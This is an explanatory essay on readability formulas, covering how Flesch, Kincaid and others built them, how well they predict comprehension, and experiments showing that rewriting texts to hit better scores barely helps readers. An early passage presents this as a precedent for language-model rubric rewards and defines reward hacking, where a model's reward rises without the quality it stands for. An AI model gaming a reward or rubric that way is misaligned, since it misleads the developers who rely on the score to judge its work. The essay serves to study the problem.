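# Readability formulas as a precedent for breaking writing quality into measurable criteria

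## What readability formulas are and how Flesch built his

A readability formula is an equation that predicts how hard a text is to read from features that anyone can count, usually the length of its sentences and the length or familiarity of its words. American educators devised the first ones in the 1920s to match schoolbooks to pupils. Newspapers, insurers and the armed forces later adopted them, some laws now require a minimum score, and Microsoft Word can calculate a document's score. The best-known formulas derive from the work of Rudolf Flesch (1911–1986), an Austrian lawyer who fled to New York in 1938 and then researched adult reading at Columbia University.

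Readability formulas raise the questions of whether good writing, or at least clear writing, can be split into parts that can be counted separately, and what happens when someone aims at those parts. A librarian can score a finished book without changing it, but a writer who edits until the score improves has a reason to change only the things that count. Editing this way could go wrong even where the librarian's scores are quite accurate.

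Both questions have come up again with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers improve these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score (the reward) for each, and changes to score higher. A program cannot check an essay against a right answer as it can a sum, so developers often write a rubric, a checklist of separate and often weighted criteria for grading a response. The grader is usually a judge, a language model that grades another model's output with or without a rubric. If developers combine the verdicts into one score by a weighted sum (additive aggregation), a good mark on one criterion can make up for a bad mark on another. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it stands for does not.

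A rubric score and a readability score are both proxies, measurable substitutes for what somebody actually wants. For readability formulas, that is comprehension, or how much of a text's meaning a reader takes in. To measure comprehension, older studies had people read a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about it. Many later ones used the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor introduced in 1953. The tester deletes words at regular intervals, typically every fifth, and readers fill in the blanks from context. *The Past, Problems, and Potential of Readability Analysis* (Lines, 2022) attributes the test's appeal to the fact that nobody has to make up questions, so the examiner's judgment doesn't affect the result. A readability formula predicts scores on tests like these, which are themselves proxies for comprehension.

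### From word lists to equations

Readability formulas began with a list of words. According to DuBay's *The Principles of Readability* (2004), the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that language teachers in Germany and Russia were using word counts to match texts to students. He began counting words in English texts around 1911, and his *Teacher's Word Book* (1921) ranked 10,000 words by frequency. In 1923 Bertha Lively and Sidney Pressey used the list to create a formula that dealt only with words. They wanted to help schools choose junior high science textbooks, because the existing ones had so many technical words that teachers spent the lesson explaining vocabulary.

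Mabel Vogel and Carleton Washburne, of Winnetka, Illinois, added sentences in 1928, and most later formulas follow their method. Anderson and Davison (1986), in *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas*, describe the data: 700 books that some 37,000 children had mentioned as ones they liked, together with the children's results on a standard reading test. Vogel and Washburne could therefore pair each book with the average reading score of the children who liked it. They then applied regression, a statistical method that finds the weights which bring an equation's predictions closest to the observed values, and arrived at this:

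Reading score = 17.43 + 0.085 × (different words per 1,000) + 0.101 × (prepositions per 1,000) + 0.604 × (words per 1,000 not on Thorndike's list) − 0.411 × (simple sentences in a sample of 75)

Anderson and Davison describe the last variable as a count of clauses, but it has a minus sign, so a higher count lowers the predicted difficulty, which fits a count of simple sentences better. The equation predicts the reading ability of the children who enjoyed a book, which Vogel and Washburne took as a sign of the book's difficulty. They did not test whether a child had understood a particular book.

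Convenience strongly influenced what went into the formulas. William Gray and Bernice Leary, who studied adults of limited reading ability for their 1935 book *What Makes a Book Readable*, sorted 228 elements that affect readability into content, style, format and organization. By DuBay's account, they found content the most important, slightly ahead of style, but could not measure content, format or organization statistically. So they concentrated on style, where they could reliably count 64 variables, and used five of them in their formula. According to Lines, researchers across the field kept to easy-to-count features of style partly for mathematical convenience and partly because they had to count by hand.

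### Flesch's Reading Ease score

Flesch joined Columbia's readability laboratory as an assistant in 1940. He tried the word-list formulas on adult reading matter and, by his own later account, got nowhere. His dissertation, *Marks of readable style* (1943), offered a formula that needed no list. Muller (1947), in *Formula for Writing*, gives its three ingredients: average sentence length, the frequency of affixes (prefixes and suffixes), and the frequency of personal references such as names and pronouns. Muller was reviewing *The art of plain talk* (1946), the bestseller in which Flesch popularized the formula. The book devotes one of its 22 chapters and an appendix to the formula, and the rest to advice. Muller thought the uninitiated might be puzzled that Flesch discussed so much that his formula did not cover, including repetition, filler words, active verbs and "unnecessary connectives".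 A connective is a word such as "because" or "although" that states how two clauses are related.

In *A new readability yardstick* (1948) Flesch simplified the method. He dropped the affixes, which were tedious to count, and used syllables, with statistically much the same results. Personal references moved into a separate "human interest" score. What remained was Flesch Reading Ease, on which a higher score means an easier text:

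Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

The first fraction is the average sentence length in words, and each additional word per sentence lowers the score by about one point. The second is the average word length in syllables. This average varies much less in English prose, mostly between one and two, which is why its multiplier is so large. An extra tenth of a syllable per word lowers the score by 8.5 points. The constant 206.835 only shifts the scores so that most prose falls between 0 and 100.

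Flesch got these numbers by fitting his equation to the *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*, a 1920s collection of school test passages with multiple-choice questions by William McCall and Lelah Crabbs of Columbia's Teachers College. *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues, 1975) reports that a passage counted as understood when readers answered 75 percent of the questions correctly. Its difficulty was therefore in effect the school grade of the pupils who reached that mark. Flesch's colleague Irving Lorge had already used the same tests for his own formula, and they were ready-made, so researchers did not have to test readers themselves. DuBay, who defends the formulas, calls the passages "far from ideal", although they remained the standard until 1969. It is a little odd that Flesch used school tests to set the weights of a formula for adult prose, since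 he had turned to adult readers because the school formulas failed for them.

Each range of scores corresponds to a reading grade level, which is the US school grade that a formula assigns to a text or a test assigns to a reader. (Children enter first grade at about six and finish twelfth at about eighteen.) The conversion below and the sample scores come from Flesch's handbook *How to Write Plain English* (1979).

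| Reading Ease | School level | Texts that Flesch scored |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 5th grade | Comics (92) |
| 80–90 | 6th grade | Consumer advertisements in magazines (82) |
| 70–80 | 7th grade | *Movie Screen* (75) |
| 60–70 | 8th and 9th grade | *Reader's Digest* (65) |
| 50–60 | 10th to 12th grade | *Atlantic Monthly* (57), *Time* (52) |
| 30–50 | College | *New York Times* (39), *Harvard Law Review* (32) |
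| 0–30 | College graduate | Standard auto insurance policy (10) |

The US Internal Revenue Code scored minus 6 on Flesch's scale. To illustrate the scale, Flesch wrote three sentences. "John loves Mary" scores 92. "John has a profound affection for Mary" scores 67. A 43-word sentence, in which John allegedly has this affection but also milder feelings for Lucy, Fran and Sue, scores 32. Flesch presents the three as increasingly complex versions of one thought, though he admits that the idea changes along the way. The last version adds three women and some doubt about John's affection, and an editor would probably have to cut most of these additions to bring the score back up to 92.

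Other researchers also combined one measure of words with one of sentences. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall published a formula in 1948 that uses sentence length and the share of words missing from a list of about 3,000 that most fourth-graders know. Such a list tests familiarity more directly than syllable counts do, but it goes out of date. Lines found that 31 percent of the Dale–Chall "easy" words, including "automobile", had become less common in print since the list was made. Robert Gunning, a consultant to newspapers and businesses, based his 1952 Fog index on sentence length and the share of words with three or more syllables.

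### The Navy's version

The formula most people meet today is the Flesch–Kincaid Grade Level, which J. Peter Kincaid and three co-authors derived for the US Navy in 1975. Navy manuals were written above the sailors' reading level, which estimates put between ninth and tenth grade, and nobody had checked Flesch's formula on military readers. It was also awkward to use, because one had to calculate a score by hand with three-decimal constants and then look up the grade in a table.

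Kincaid and colleagues began the derivation with 23 passages from training manuals. They tried them on 30 psychology students and dropped five as too easy or too hard. The remaining 18 averaged 170 words and covered topics such as patching a pipe, washing clothes in sea water and when to salute. The researchers deleted every fifth word to make cloze tests. They recruited 569 people, mostly new enlistees fresh from high school, at four technical schools on two bases, and could use the results of 531. Each person first took a standard reading test that gave them a grade level, then filled in the blanks in nine of the 18 passages. Only the exact missing word counted as correct.

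A passage received the grade at which half of the sailors reading at that grade filled in at least 35 percent of the blanks. This sounds lenient, but earlier research had found that 35 to 40 percent on a cloze test corresponds to about 75 percent on multiple-choice questions. The grades ran from 5.5 to 16.3. With these as the values to predict, regression on the passages' sentence lengths and syllable counts produced the new equation:

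Grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

On this scale, a lower score means easier text. Flesch–Kincaid uses the same two fractions as Reading Ease but weights them differently. An extra tenth of a syllable per word worsens a Reading Ease score as much as 8.3 extra words per sentence, but it worsens a Flesch–Kincaid score only as much as three extra words per sentence. Shortening sentences therefore improves the score more, relative to using shorter words, under Flesch–Kincaid than under Reading Ease.

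Kincaid and his co-authors knew that splitting sentences was the easy way to change a score. Two other military formulas of the time counted only words, and the Navy report acknowledges that this has advantages when someone uses a formula to rewrite existing material, since it is "fairly simple to simply cut sentences in two". Kincaid and his co-authors still included sentence length because it improved the predictions. In one variant of the formula, it let the equation account for 16 percentage points more of the differences between passages. That is a strong reason to include it when grading existing manuals. But they also expected the formulas to make Navy material easier to understand, and for that purpose the ease of splitting sentences is a more serious problem than they acknowledged.

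### What Flesch wanted the score for

Specialists often warned against revising a text by formula. Anderson and Davison credit two leading specialists, Jeanne Chall and George Klare, with saying clearly that simpler words and sentences do not consistently improve understanding. Flesch, however, recommended revising by formula in his 1979 handbook. He estimated that 98 or 99 percent of people lack a natural gift for plain English, and he said they need a yardstick to check their progress. If a draft is too hard for its audience, he wrote, "you shorten the words and sentences until you get the score you want".

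Garner's *Plain talk* presents an "interview" with Flesch, assembled almost entirely from the wording of his 1946 and 1949 books. It opens with the complaint that writers can never be sure whether their audience understands them. As long as they only guess, they cannot tell whether they are getting better or worse. A readability score gives them immediate feedback without a panel of readers. The same books also warn against simplifying too far, into "primer style".

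Flesch also believed that his counts measured causes of difficulty. He argued that the mind makes tentative guesses at the meaning as the eyes move along, and stops only at a major punctuation mark to add up what it has taken in, so a longer sentence makes it hold more in suspense. Similarly, he thought "unmistakably" gives the reader more to think about than "take" because it has two prefixes and two suffixes. If he was right, shortening sentences and words should make reading easier, and the score is a fair target. But a formula can work even if he was wrong. Sirico, in *Readability Studies*, quotes a definition based only on the text features that "best predict text difficulty", and a feature can predict difficulty because it tends to occur in hard texts, whether or not it makes them hard. There is some reason to doubt that syllables make words hard. The Government of Canada's *Readability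 formulas, programs and tools* gives the examples of "ennui", "writ" and "nadir", which are hard words that any syllable count treats as easy.

Flesch advised writers who wanted a better score to replace words that have prefixes and suffixes, so that "available" becomes "in stock". He also told them to "sprinkle periods" over the text, turning subordinate clauses into separate sentences, and reassured them that many of these could begin with "And" or "But".

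Flesch's own rewriting went further. Oxford University Press' *Reading, writing and readability* reprints a Federal Trade Commission rule that required funeral homes to display their three cheapest caskets along with the others. Flesch cut the rule from 72 words to 32, still in two sentences. His version reads far better, and most of the gain comes from addressing the funeral director as "you" and removing the legal padding. But it also changes the law slightly. The original lets a home that displays fewer than twelve caskets show any one of the three cheapest, while Flesch's version requires the cheapest.

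Flesch taught two kinds of revision without separating them. Writing to the formula means changing a text only to improve its score, for example by adding periods until the ​score is right. Readable-writing revision means following general guidelines to choose more familiar words and simpler sentences, and expecting the score to improve as a result. His casket rule is closer to readable-writing revision.

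### A worked example

A pair of sentences about a light switch, used by Anderson and Davison, shows on a small scale what writing to the formula can do. "The lights went off because I moved the switch" is one sentence of nine words and ten syllables, since only "because" has two. The Flesch–Kincaid equation gives 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × (10 ÷ 9) − 15.59, which is 1.0, or first grade.

Following the tip about periods gives "I moved the switch. The lights went off." This has eight words, eight syllables and two sentences, an average of four words per sentence and one syllable per word. The equation gives 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or −2.2. The score has improved by more than three grades, and Reading Ease has risen from 104 to 118. About two of the three grades come from the shorter sentences and the rest from losing the only two-syllable word, which was also the only word that stated the cause.

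A reader may well supply it, but Anderson and Davison point out that the two short sentences can also mean that the lights went off first and the speaker moved the switch to turn them back on. The explicit version of that reading, "I moved the switch because the lights went off", also has nine words and ten syllables and scores 1.0. The two explicit versions make opposite causal claims but get identical scores, while the version that leaves the cause unstated is rated easiest. Starting the second sentence with "And", as Flesch would permit, raises the score by only 0.2 of a grade and makes the order of events clear, though still not the cause.

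Eight or nine words are too few for a serious score, and a grade below zero is meaningless. Flesch designed his formula for samples of 100 words, but the effect persists at that length. In a 100-word passage of five sentences, adding one period lowers the average sentence length from 20 words to 16.7 and the Flesch–Kincaid grade by 1.3.

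## How well the formulas predict difficulty

Readability formulas may predict difficulty well for texts written without the score in mind, even though a writer can improve a score by adding a few periods that don't make the text easier to read. For much of the twentieth century, the evidence that they predict it well looked very strong.

Researchers usually report how well a formula predicts difficulty as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 1 means that difficulty rises exactly in line with the formula's predictions, and an r of 0 means that the two are unrelated. Squaring r gives the share of the variance that the formula explains, which is roughly how much of the difference in difficulty between texts it accounts for. Vogel and Washburne's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the average reading scores of the children who liked each book, so their formula explained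 about 72 percent of the variance.

John Bormuth of the University of Chicago found even higher figures by testing comprehension directly. In 1966 he gave cloze tests on 20 passages to all 675 pupils in grades four to eight of a California school district. Anderson and Davison report that features of the text explained 80 to 85 percent of the variance in the results. His 1969 study used 330 passages and 2,600 pupils and, by DuBay's account, collected over two million responses. Bormuth examined 164 features of the passages and built 24 formulas, some with as many as 20 variables. He found that one measure of words and one of sentences predicted difficulty almost as well as the formulas with more variables.

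Other formulas have lower coefficients. According to DuBay, Flesch Reading Ease correlates at 0.70 with the 1925 edition of the school tests that Flesch fitted it to, and at 0.64 with the 1950 edition. The Dale–Chall formula also reaches 0.70. Edmund Coleman's four formulas of 1965 reach 0.86 to 0.91, but he fitted them to cloze scores, which DuBay says consistently give higher coefficients than multiple-choice tests. This makes formulas hard to rank by coefficient. Carlson, in *Clozing the Readability Gap*, recommends one of Bormuth's formulas partly because its coefficient of 0.81 is higher than the 0.77 for Irving Lorge's. But Bormuth used cloze tests and Lorge used multiple-choice questions, and the difference in tests alone could explain so small a gap.

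The formulas' defenders mostly make modest claims for them. George Klare and his colleagues wrote in 1969 that scores are "better thought of as rough guides than as highly accurate values". Klare and Jeanne Chall warned about revising by formula, but still held that vocabulary and sentence complexity account for much of the difference in how well people understand texts. DuBay considers alternatives such as testing documents on users helpful and even necessary, but says they cannot give an objective prediction of difficulty. A formula can give one in seconds without any readers, which makes it useful for screening texts to find those that need a closer look.

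DuBay gives the example of a 2003 study in which Mark Wegner and Deborah Girasek scored 107 sets of instructions for installing child car seats. The instructions averaged a tenth-grade reading level, while the average American adult reads at about a seventh-grade level. Testing all 107 sets on parents would have been a big project. The scores are a good reason to review the instructions, but they don't show that difficult wording makes parents install the seats wrongly. The three-grade gap is also probably too large, because the study used the SMOG formula. DuBay notes that SMOG gives higher grades than most formulas because its author defined understanding a passage as answering every question about it correctly.

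### What averaging does to the figures

Anderson and Davison agree that formulas explain 60 to 80 percent or more of the variance in studies like these, but they call the weight of this evidence an illusion. They object mainly that researchers averaged across the readers in each grade before fitting the equations, while most users want to know whether a particular person can read a particular text.

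Suppose that many people each take a test on one passage from a large set, and that the variance of their scores is 160. Of this, 16 comes from the features that the formula counts, 4 from other differences between the passages, and 140 from differences among readers in skill, knowledge, interest and luck. The formula then explains 16 out of 160, or 10 percent, of the variance in individual scores.

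If 100 people read each passage and the researcher keeps only their average, most of the differences between readers cancel out, and their contribution falls from 140 to 1.4. The formula now explains 16 of a total of 21.4, or 75 percent, although neither its predictions nor the readers have changed.

Which percentage matters depends on who is using the formula. Anderson and Davison think almost all users are like teachers and librarians, who choose books for individuals or small groups. DuBay, who defends the formulas, says a seventh-grade teacher typically has pupils whose reading ranges from a second-grade to a twelfth-grade level. An average over many readers is little help to that teacher in judging any one pupil. A tax office that writes to millions of people has more reason to care about the average, and for its purposes the higher figure is fairer than Anderson and Davison allow.

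A text can be easy for some readers and hard for others, even when a formula correctly predicts its average difficulty. In a 1979 experiment that DuBay cites, people who knew more about baseball remembered more of a passage about it. A formula gives the passage a single grade, which could be right for the average reader but badly wrong for both fans and people who have never seen a game.

Anderson and Davison's other statistical objection is that a wider range of texts in a study raises the correlation, even if the formula's typical error stays the same. A formula that is often wrong by two grades will still separate first-grade primers from high school physics books almost perfectly. It will be much less useful for ranking ten books that all roughly suit seventh-graders, because its errors are as large as the differences between the books.

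In 1975, Rodriguez and Hansen repeated Bormuth's 1966 study with only seventh-graders and texts suitable for them. Anderson and Davison report that the text features explained 20 to 40 percent of the variance, compared with 80 to 85 percent in Bormuth's study. Bormuth's passages ranged from fourth- to eighth-grade level, according to DuBay, so even a moderately wide range seems to raise the figures a good deal. Still, 20 to 40 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 to 0.63, which is useful for a first check that takes almost no effort.

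According to Anderson and Davison, the proper analysis would keep the variation among both individual readers and texts, but as far as they knew, nobody had done it. They wrote that they would not be surprised if the best formulas turned out to explain about 10 percent of the variance in individual scores. This figure is a conjecture. The closest data they offered come from a study by Nagy, Anderson and Herman, in which 352 pupils read textbook passages containing difficult words. Four formulas explained on average only 1 percent of the variance in how well the pupils learned those words. But pupils can understand a passage without learning its new words, so this result is weak evidence about comprehension.

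### Recent comparisons with readers' ratings

Researchers who build software to summarize or simplify texts still rely on the old formulas. Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, surveyed work on plain language summarization, which turns scientific papers and other complex documents into summaries for the public. They found 18 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics. Flesch–Kincaid was the most popular measure, and only four of the papers used a language model to judge readability. Three competitions in the field account for another 81 papers, and the organizers of the two largest scored entries with Flesch–Kincaid and Dale–Chall.

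Cachola and colleagues then checked eight formulas against human ratings of how easy 60 summaries were to read, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experts had written some of the summaries and the language model GPT-3 had written the others. Flesch–Kincaid correlated with the average ratings at only 0.16, and so explained less than 3 percent of the variance. Flesch Reading Ease reached 0.29, and Dale–Chall had the highest correlation of the eight, at 0.37. The Coleman–Liau formula, which counts letters instead of syllables, reached 0.36.

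The two Flesch formulas differ only in their weights, so Flesch–Kincaid must have done worse because it gives more weight to sentence length. For these summaries, word length seems to have predicted the ratings better than sentence length did.

Five language models did better than every formula, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. The best was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Cachola and colleagues told the models to use their own judgment and not to apply readability formulas. They tried three prompts and reported results from the best one, which slightly favors the models. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

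Each of these correlations could easily be off by 0.2 or more, because they come from only 60 summaries of ten papers. Anderson and Davison would have predicted low correlations, since summaries of scientific papers are a narrow range of texts. But the narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because the language models rated the same 60 summaries and did much better.

Flesch–Kincaid put a summary about diagnosing lung damage from a patient's breath at college level, although readers gave it 4.05 out of 5. The summary uses the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" and explains that this is "a very serious lung disease". The formula counts the term's many syllables but doesn't account for the explanation. It also scores acronyms as easy because they are short, whether or not readers know them. When Cachola and colleagues compared ten collections of scientific summaries, Flesch–Kincaid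 correctly ranked the one for children as the most readable, but it ranked abstracts of computer science papers second, while Llama ranked them last.

Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Readability Reconsidered* and found the formulas somewhat more useful. They used five collections of texts that people had rated or assigned to a level, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of text pairs that a formula puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it reverses. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0 means the formula gets half the pairs right, and 0.58 means it gets 79 percent right. The table gives absolute values because some scales run from easy to hard and others from hard to easy.

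| Texts | Number | Flesch Reading Ease | Flesch–Kincaid | Dale–Chall | Best language model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 180 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | 897 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Human answers to "why" questions | 117 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
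| School science explanations, grades 1–12 | 2,295 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The formulas did moderately well on the human answers, coming close to the scores that language models got on other collections. Elsewhere they mostly put about two-thirds of the pairs in the right order. Flesch–Kincaid was again weakest on scientific summaries, the kind of text for which Cachola and colleagues found it most popular. They recommend that researchers stop using it for such summaries.

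The best traditional measure across the five collections was a simple count of difficult words, rather than a formula. Part of its success may come from text length, because longer texts usually have more difficult words and people rated GPT-4's longer answers as more advanced. But readers also seem to pay most attention to words. When Belem and colleagues analyzed the reasons people gave for their ratings of 90 of GPT-4's answers, wording and terminology came up most often. People also often mentioned two things that no standard formula measures: examples and analogies for answers they rated as elementary, and the level at which schools teach the topic for harder ones.

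### Ratings, comprehension and reading speed

Ratings measure how easy people think a text is, which may differ from how much they understand. Bormuth and the Navy researchers fitted their formulas to comprehension tests, and Mesmer, Hiebert and colleagues note that others have used teachers' ratings or publishers' reading levels. A formula can predict one of these measures well and another badly. Flesch–Kincaid's coefficient of 0.16 therefore shows that the older coefficients don't apply to every use, but it doesn't refute them.

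Raters may even prefer a text that leaves something out. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) compared ratings of 600 simplified sentences with eight formulas and 1,066 other measurements. The strongest correlation with rated simplicity was only slightly above 0.2, and none of the formulas made the top ten. Sentences with more connectives tended to be rated less simple, with a correlation of −0.17. This tendency is weak, but the formulas also tend to score text with fewer connectives as simpler. A rater could well judge the two short sentences about the light switch simpler than the version with "because" and not notice what is missing.

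Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, measured how smoothly people read by recording the eye movements of 638 adults. The participants read paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, either in the original or in a version that language teachers had simplified. Native speakers spent about 12 milliseconds less per word on the simplified versions, and other readers about 32 milliseconds less. Gruteke Klein and colleagues also cite several studies in which native-speaking adults read some texts much more easily than others but answered questions about them almost equally well.

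The researchers then tested whether the change in a formula's score from the original to the simplified version predicted the change in reading ease. They measured reading ease by the time readers spent on each word, how many words they skipped and how often their eyes jumped back. Six traditional formulas and two commercial systems used in schools predicted the change in reading ease poorly. So did language models, including GPT-5, although they had predicted ratings well. The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how unlikely each word is given the words before it. Average word length also did well, and the two formulas that track it most closely, Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau, were the best of the traditional ones.

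The formulas predicted difficulty better when Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared paragraphs on different subjects instead of two versions of the same paragraph, so part of their success seems to come from subject matter. An article about monetary policy probably has longer words and sentences than one about a lost dog, and it would probably still be harder if both had the same score. This helps a librarian sorting books, because a formula that detects difficult subjects will usually pick out difficult books.

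An editor, by contrast, changes a text's wording but keeps its subject. A correlation between finished texts cannot show what happens when someone shortens only the words and sentences. DuBay writes that in reading research "investigators look for correlations instead of causes". The eye-tracking study comes closer to testing the effect of editing because it compares two versions of the same text, but the teachers simplified by intuition and were not aiming at a score. To find out whether a better score helps readers, researchers have to revise texts by the formula and test people on both versions.

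## Experiments that rewrote texts to get better scores

In most experiments on revising by formula, a researcher rewrites a text until it scores several grades lower. One group of readers gets the original, a similar group gets the new version, and both answer the same questions.

In 1963 George Klare found only six controlled experiments on changing a text's words or sentences. One, which simplified the vocabulary, found an improvement. In 1962 Edmund Coleman tested sentence length by following Flesch's guidelines to make two versions of a section of a psychology textbook. Sentences averaged 38.6 words in one version and 15.4 in the other, a gap that alone changes the Flesch–Kincaid score by nine grades. The difference in comprehension was only marginally significant, so Coleman could barely rule out chance.

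Later tests did little better. In 1974 Siegel, Lautman and Burkett simplified the words and sentences of technical material and improved its score by 3.5 grades, but only one of their three experiments showed even a marginally significant gain. *Operational Consequences of Literacy Gap* (Kniffin, 1979) reported no gain among Air Force personnel who read at an eighth- or tenth-grade level, even from text four grades below their level.

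Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, describe these early tests before reporting a much larger one of their own, on US Navy recruits. (Other researchers often cite the same experiments as Duffy and Kabance, from a separate publication.)

### The Navy experiments

The Navy wanted an answer because it had an estimated 25 million pages of technical manuals and added or revised 400,000 a year, far too many to test on sailors. The armed services were also increasingly writing readability scores into their specifications.

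Duffy and U'Ren took eight passages from the Nelson-Denny Reading Test, a standard American test with five-choice questions. Four passages told stories and four explained something. One had 597 words and the others about 200. The researchers made three new versions of each. The first replaced words that did not appear on lists of common words. This changed 13 percent of all the words, and the average length of the changed words fell from 3.2 syllables to 1.8. The second version kept the original words but turned every sentence into a simple sentence with at most two phrases, which cut the average sentence length from 21.3 words to 9.8. The third combined both changes.

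The original passages averaged grade 11.5 on Flesch–Kincaid. Simpler words brought this down to 10.1, simpler sentences to 7.3, and both together to 5.5. The Fog index fell even further, from 15.1 to 7.4. But simplifying the words of one passage raised its grade from 13.3 to 15.4, perhaps because a common substitute can take more words than the rare word it replaces, as when "undisturbed" became "without being bothered" in another passage.

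The readers were 1,169 male recruits about halfway through their training in San Diego. Recruits there were typically 17 to 20 years old, and about 90 percent had finished high school. Each man first took another form of the reading test so that the researchers could compare weaker and stronger readers. He then read only one of the four versions.

In the first experiment, 230 recruits looked at the questions, read the passage once at a slow 100 words a minute, and then answered the questions. This resembles looking up a particular fact in a manual, and such tasks made up 70 percent of the job reading that Navy personnel described in interviews. Recruits got 60.0 percent of the answers right with the original words and 63.3 percent with simpler ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the test statistic implies that the true gain could be anything from about half a percentage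 point to six. Shorter sentences brought no significant gain. The weaker half of the recruits, who typically read at about grade 8.7, did slightly worse with the version that had both simpler words and shorter sentences than with the original, although its readability score was six grades easier.

People with enough time may struggle through a difficult text, so the second experiment gave 571 recruits just over half as much time as before. They had each passage and its questions side by side, as in the ordinary reading test. Half of them answered none of the last ten questions. Simpler words raised the weakest readers' scores from 26.0 to 30.7 percent. Part of this gain may have come from working faster, because accuracy on the questions that weak and middling readers attempted rose only from 56 to 58 percent. The researchers excluded the strongest readers, whom random assignment had split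 unevenly, but an analysis that included them reached the same conclusions.

The third experiment used a cloze test, because people can often answer the questions in published reading tests without reading the passage. With no time limit, 124 recruits filled in blanks that replaced every fifth word of two passages. No version was significantly easier than another, and the one with both changes beat the original by only 1.5 percentage points. On its own this is weak evidence, since each version had only 31 readers and the researchers had to adjust for differences in reading skill between the groups. But the result is hard to reconcile with the Navy's standard for Flesch–Kincaid, by which half the people who read at a passage's grade level fill in at least 35 percent of the blanks. Recruits in the other experiments typically read at about tenth-grade level, so these recruits should have scored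 much higher than 35 percent on passages rewritten to around fifth or sixth grade, but the averages stayed close to 38 percent.

In the first three experiments, recruits could search for particular answers or work on one phrase at a time. The fourth experiment, with 244 recruits, made them remember what they read. It used the same timing as the first but did not show the questions in advance. Simpler words again helped stronger readers almost not at all, but raised weaker readers' scores by 13 percent, the only improvement in the study that Duffy and U'Ren considered large enough to matter. Weaker readers also did a little better with shorter sentences, though chance could explain that. With both changes, they did worse than with simpler words alone.

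The most helpful version was therefore the one whose score improved least, by 1.4 grades. An editor choosing by score would have picked the version at grade 5.5 instead.

Even the 13 percent may be too high, because the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the questions as well as the passages. *Effect of writing style as measured by the Flesch Reading Ease formula* (1978), a master's thesis from Iowa State University, cites an old objection by Irving Lorge that multiple-choice tests also measure how well people understand the questions. Easier questions can't be the whole explanation, though, because the questions were just as easy in the first experiment, where simpler words gained the weaker readers only one percentage point.

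Duffy and U'Ren think memory made the difference. Someone who doesn't know what the questions will be has to organize and store the whole passage, and familiar words may make that easier. Someone looking for one fact can discard everything else. The 1974 experiments by Siegel and his colleagues fit this account, since their revised material helped when people studied it for a later test but not when they used it as a reference manual.

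### Scores that predicted comprehension but didn't improve it

The gains might have been small only because the questions were too crude to detect differences in difficulty. Duffy and U'Ren checked this in a fifth analysis. Within each version, they correlated the Flesch–Kincaid grades of the eight passages with the average number of correct answers about each. A negative coefficient means that recruits answered fewer questions correctly about passages with higher grades.

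| Version | Average grade | Correlation when recruits saw the questions first | Correlation when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5 | −0.70 | −0.57 |
| Simpler words | 10.1 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Simpler sentences | 7.3 | −0.65 | −0.68 |
| Both | 5.5 | −0.77 | −0.84 |

Six of the eight coefficients are fairly strong. Recruits found some passages harder than others, their answers to the questions showed it, and the formula mostly predicted which passages would be harder. Yet in the same experiments, lowering the grade level of every passage hardly changed how well recruits answered.

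With both changes, the fourth passage's grade fell from 13.3 to 8.2, slightly below the first passage's original 8.5. If long words and sentences had caused the difficulty, recruits should have found the rewritten fourth passage about as easy as the original first one. But it was probably still one of the hardest. It still had the highest grade of the eight passages rewritten with both changes, the version in which grades and correct answers were most closely related, and the average number of correct answers had barely changed. The subject and the ideas seem the most likely cause, since the rewriting didn't change them. Passages with harder ideas apparently started with longer words and sentences, and kept somewhat longer ones even after the researchers had simplified them all.

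A correlation based on eight passages is very imprecise. The near-zero figures for the version with simpler words are puzzling, but chance is a better guess than the removal of difficult vocabulary that the formula had been detecting. The version with both changes also had simpler vocabulary, and its correlations are the strongest in the table. Eileen Entin and Klare had meanwhile found a correlation of only 0.10 for passages from another form of the same test, or 0.41 after correcting for questions that people could answer without reading. Their readers were university students with plenty of time.

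### Changing only the words

In the Navy experiments, simpler words helped more than shorter sentences. Other researchers have studied vocabulary alone, sometimes by making a text harder. Freebody and Anderson took nine sixth-grade social studies texts and replaced a sixth or a third of the content words with more difficult synonyms, so that "falling" became "descending" and "plants" became "flora". Anderson and Davison report that in this and three related studies, word difficulty explained an average of 4 percent of the variance in comprehension. Freebody and Anderson concluded that "it takes a surprisingly high proportion of difficult vocabulary items" to reliably harm comprehension.

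If half of a group of pupils read the easy version and half read the hard one, and the version explained 4 percent of the variance in their individual scores, the two halves would differ by about 0.4 standard deviations. An average pupil with the hard version would score at about the 34th percentile of those with the easy version. A school would want to undo a loss that large, but causing it took replacing between a sixth and a third of the content words. The Navy researchers replaced a similar share, 26 percent, to make their text easier.

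Teaching readers the hard words also makes a text's vocabulary easier, and it leaves the sentences unchanged. Anderson and Davison describe a 1978 study in which Jenkins, Pany and Schreck drilled children on 12 difficult words. The children learned the words, but did no better than untaught children at retelling a story that contained them or at filling in its blanks. A group led by Beck did improve fourth-graders' comprehension by teaching them 108 words, such as "glutton" and "filch", in 75 half-hour lessons over five months.

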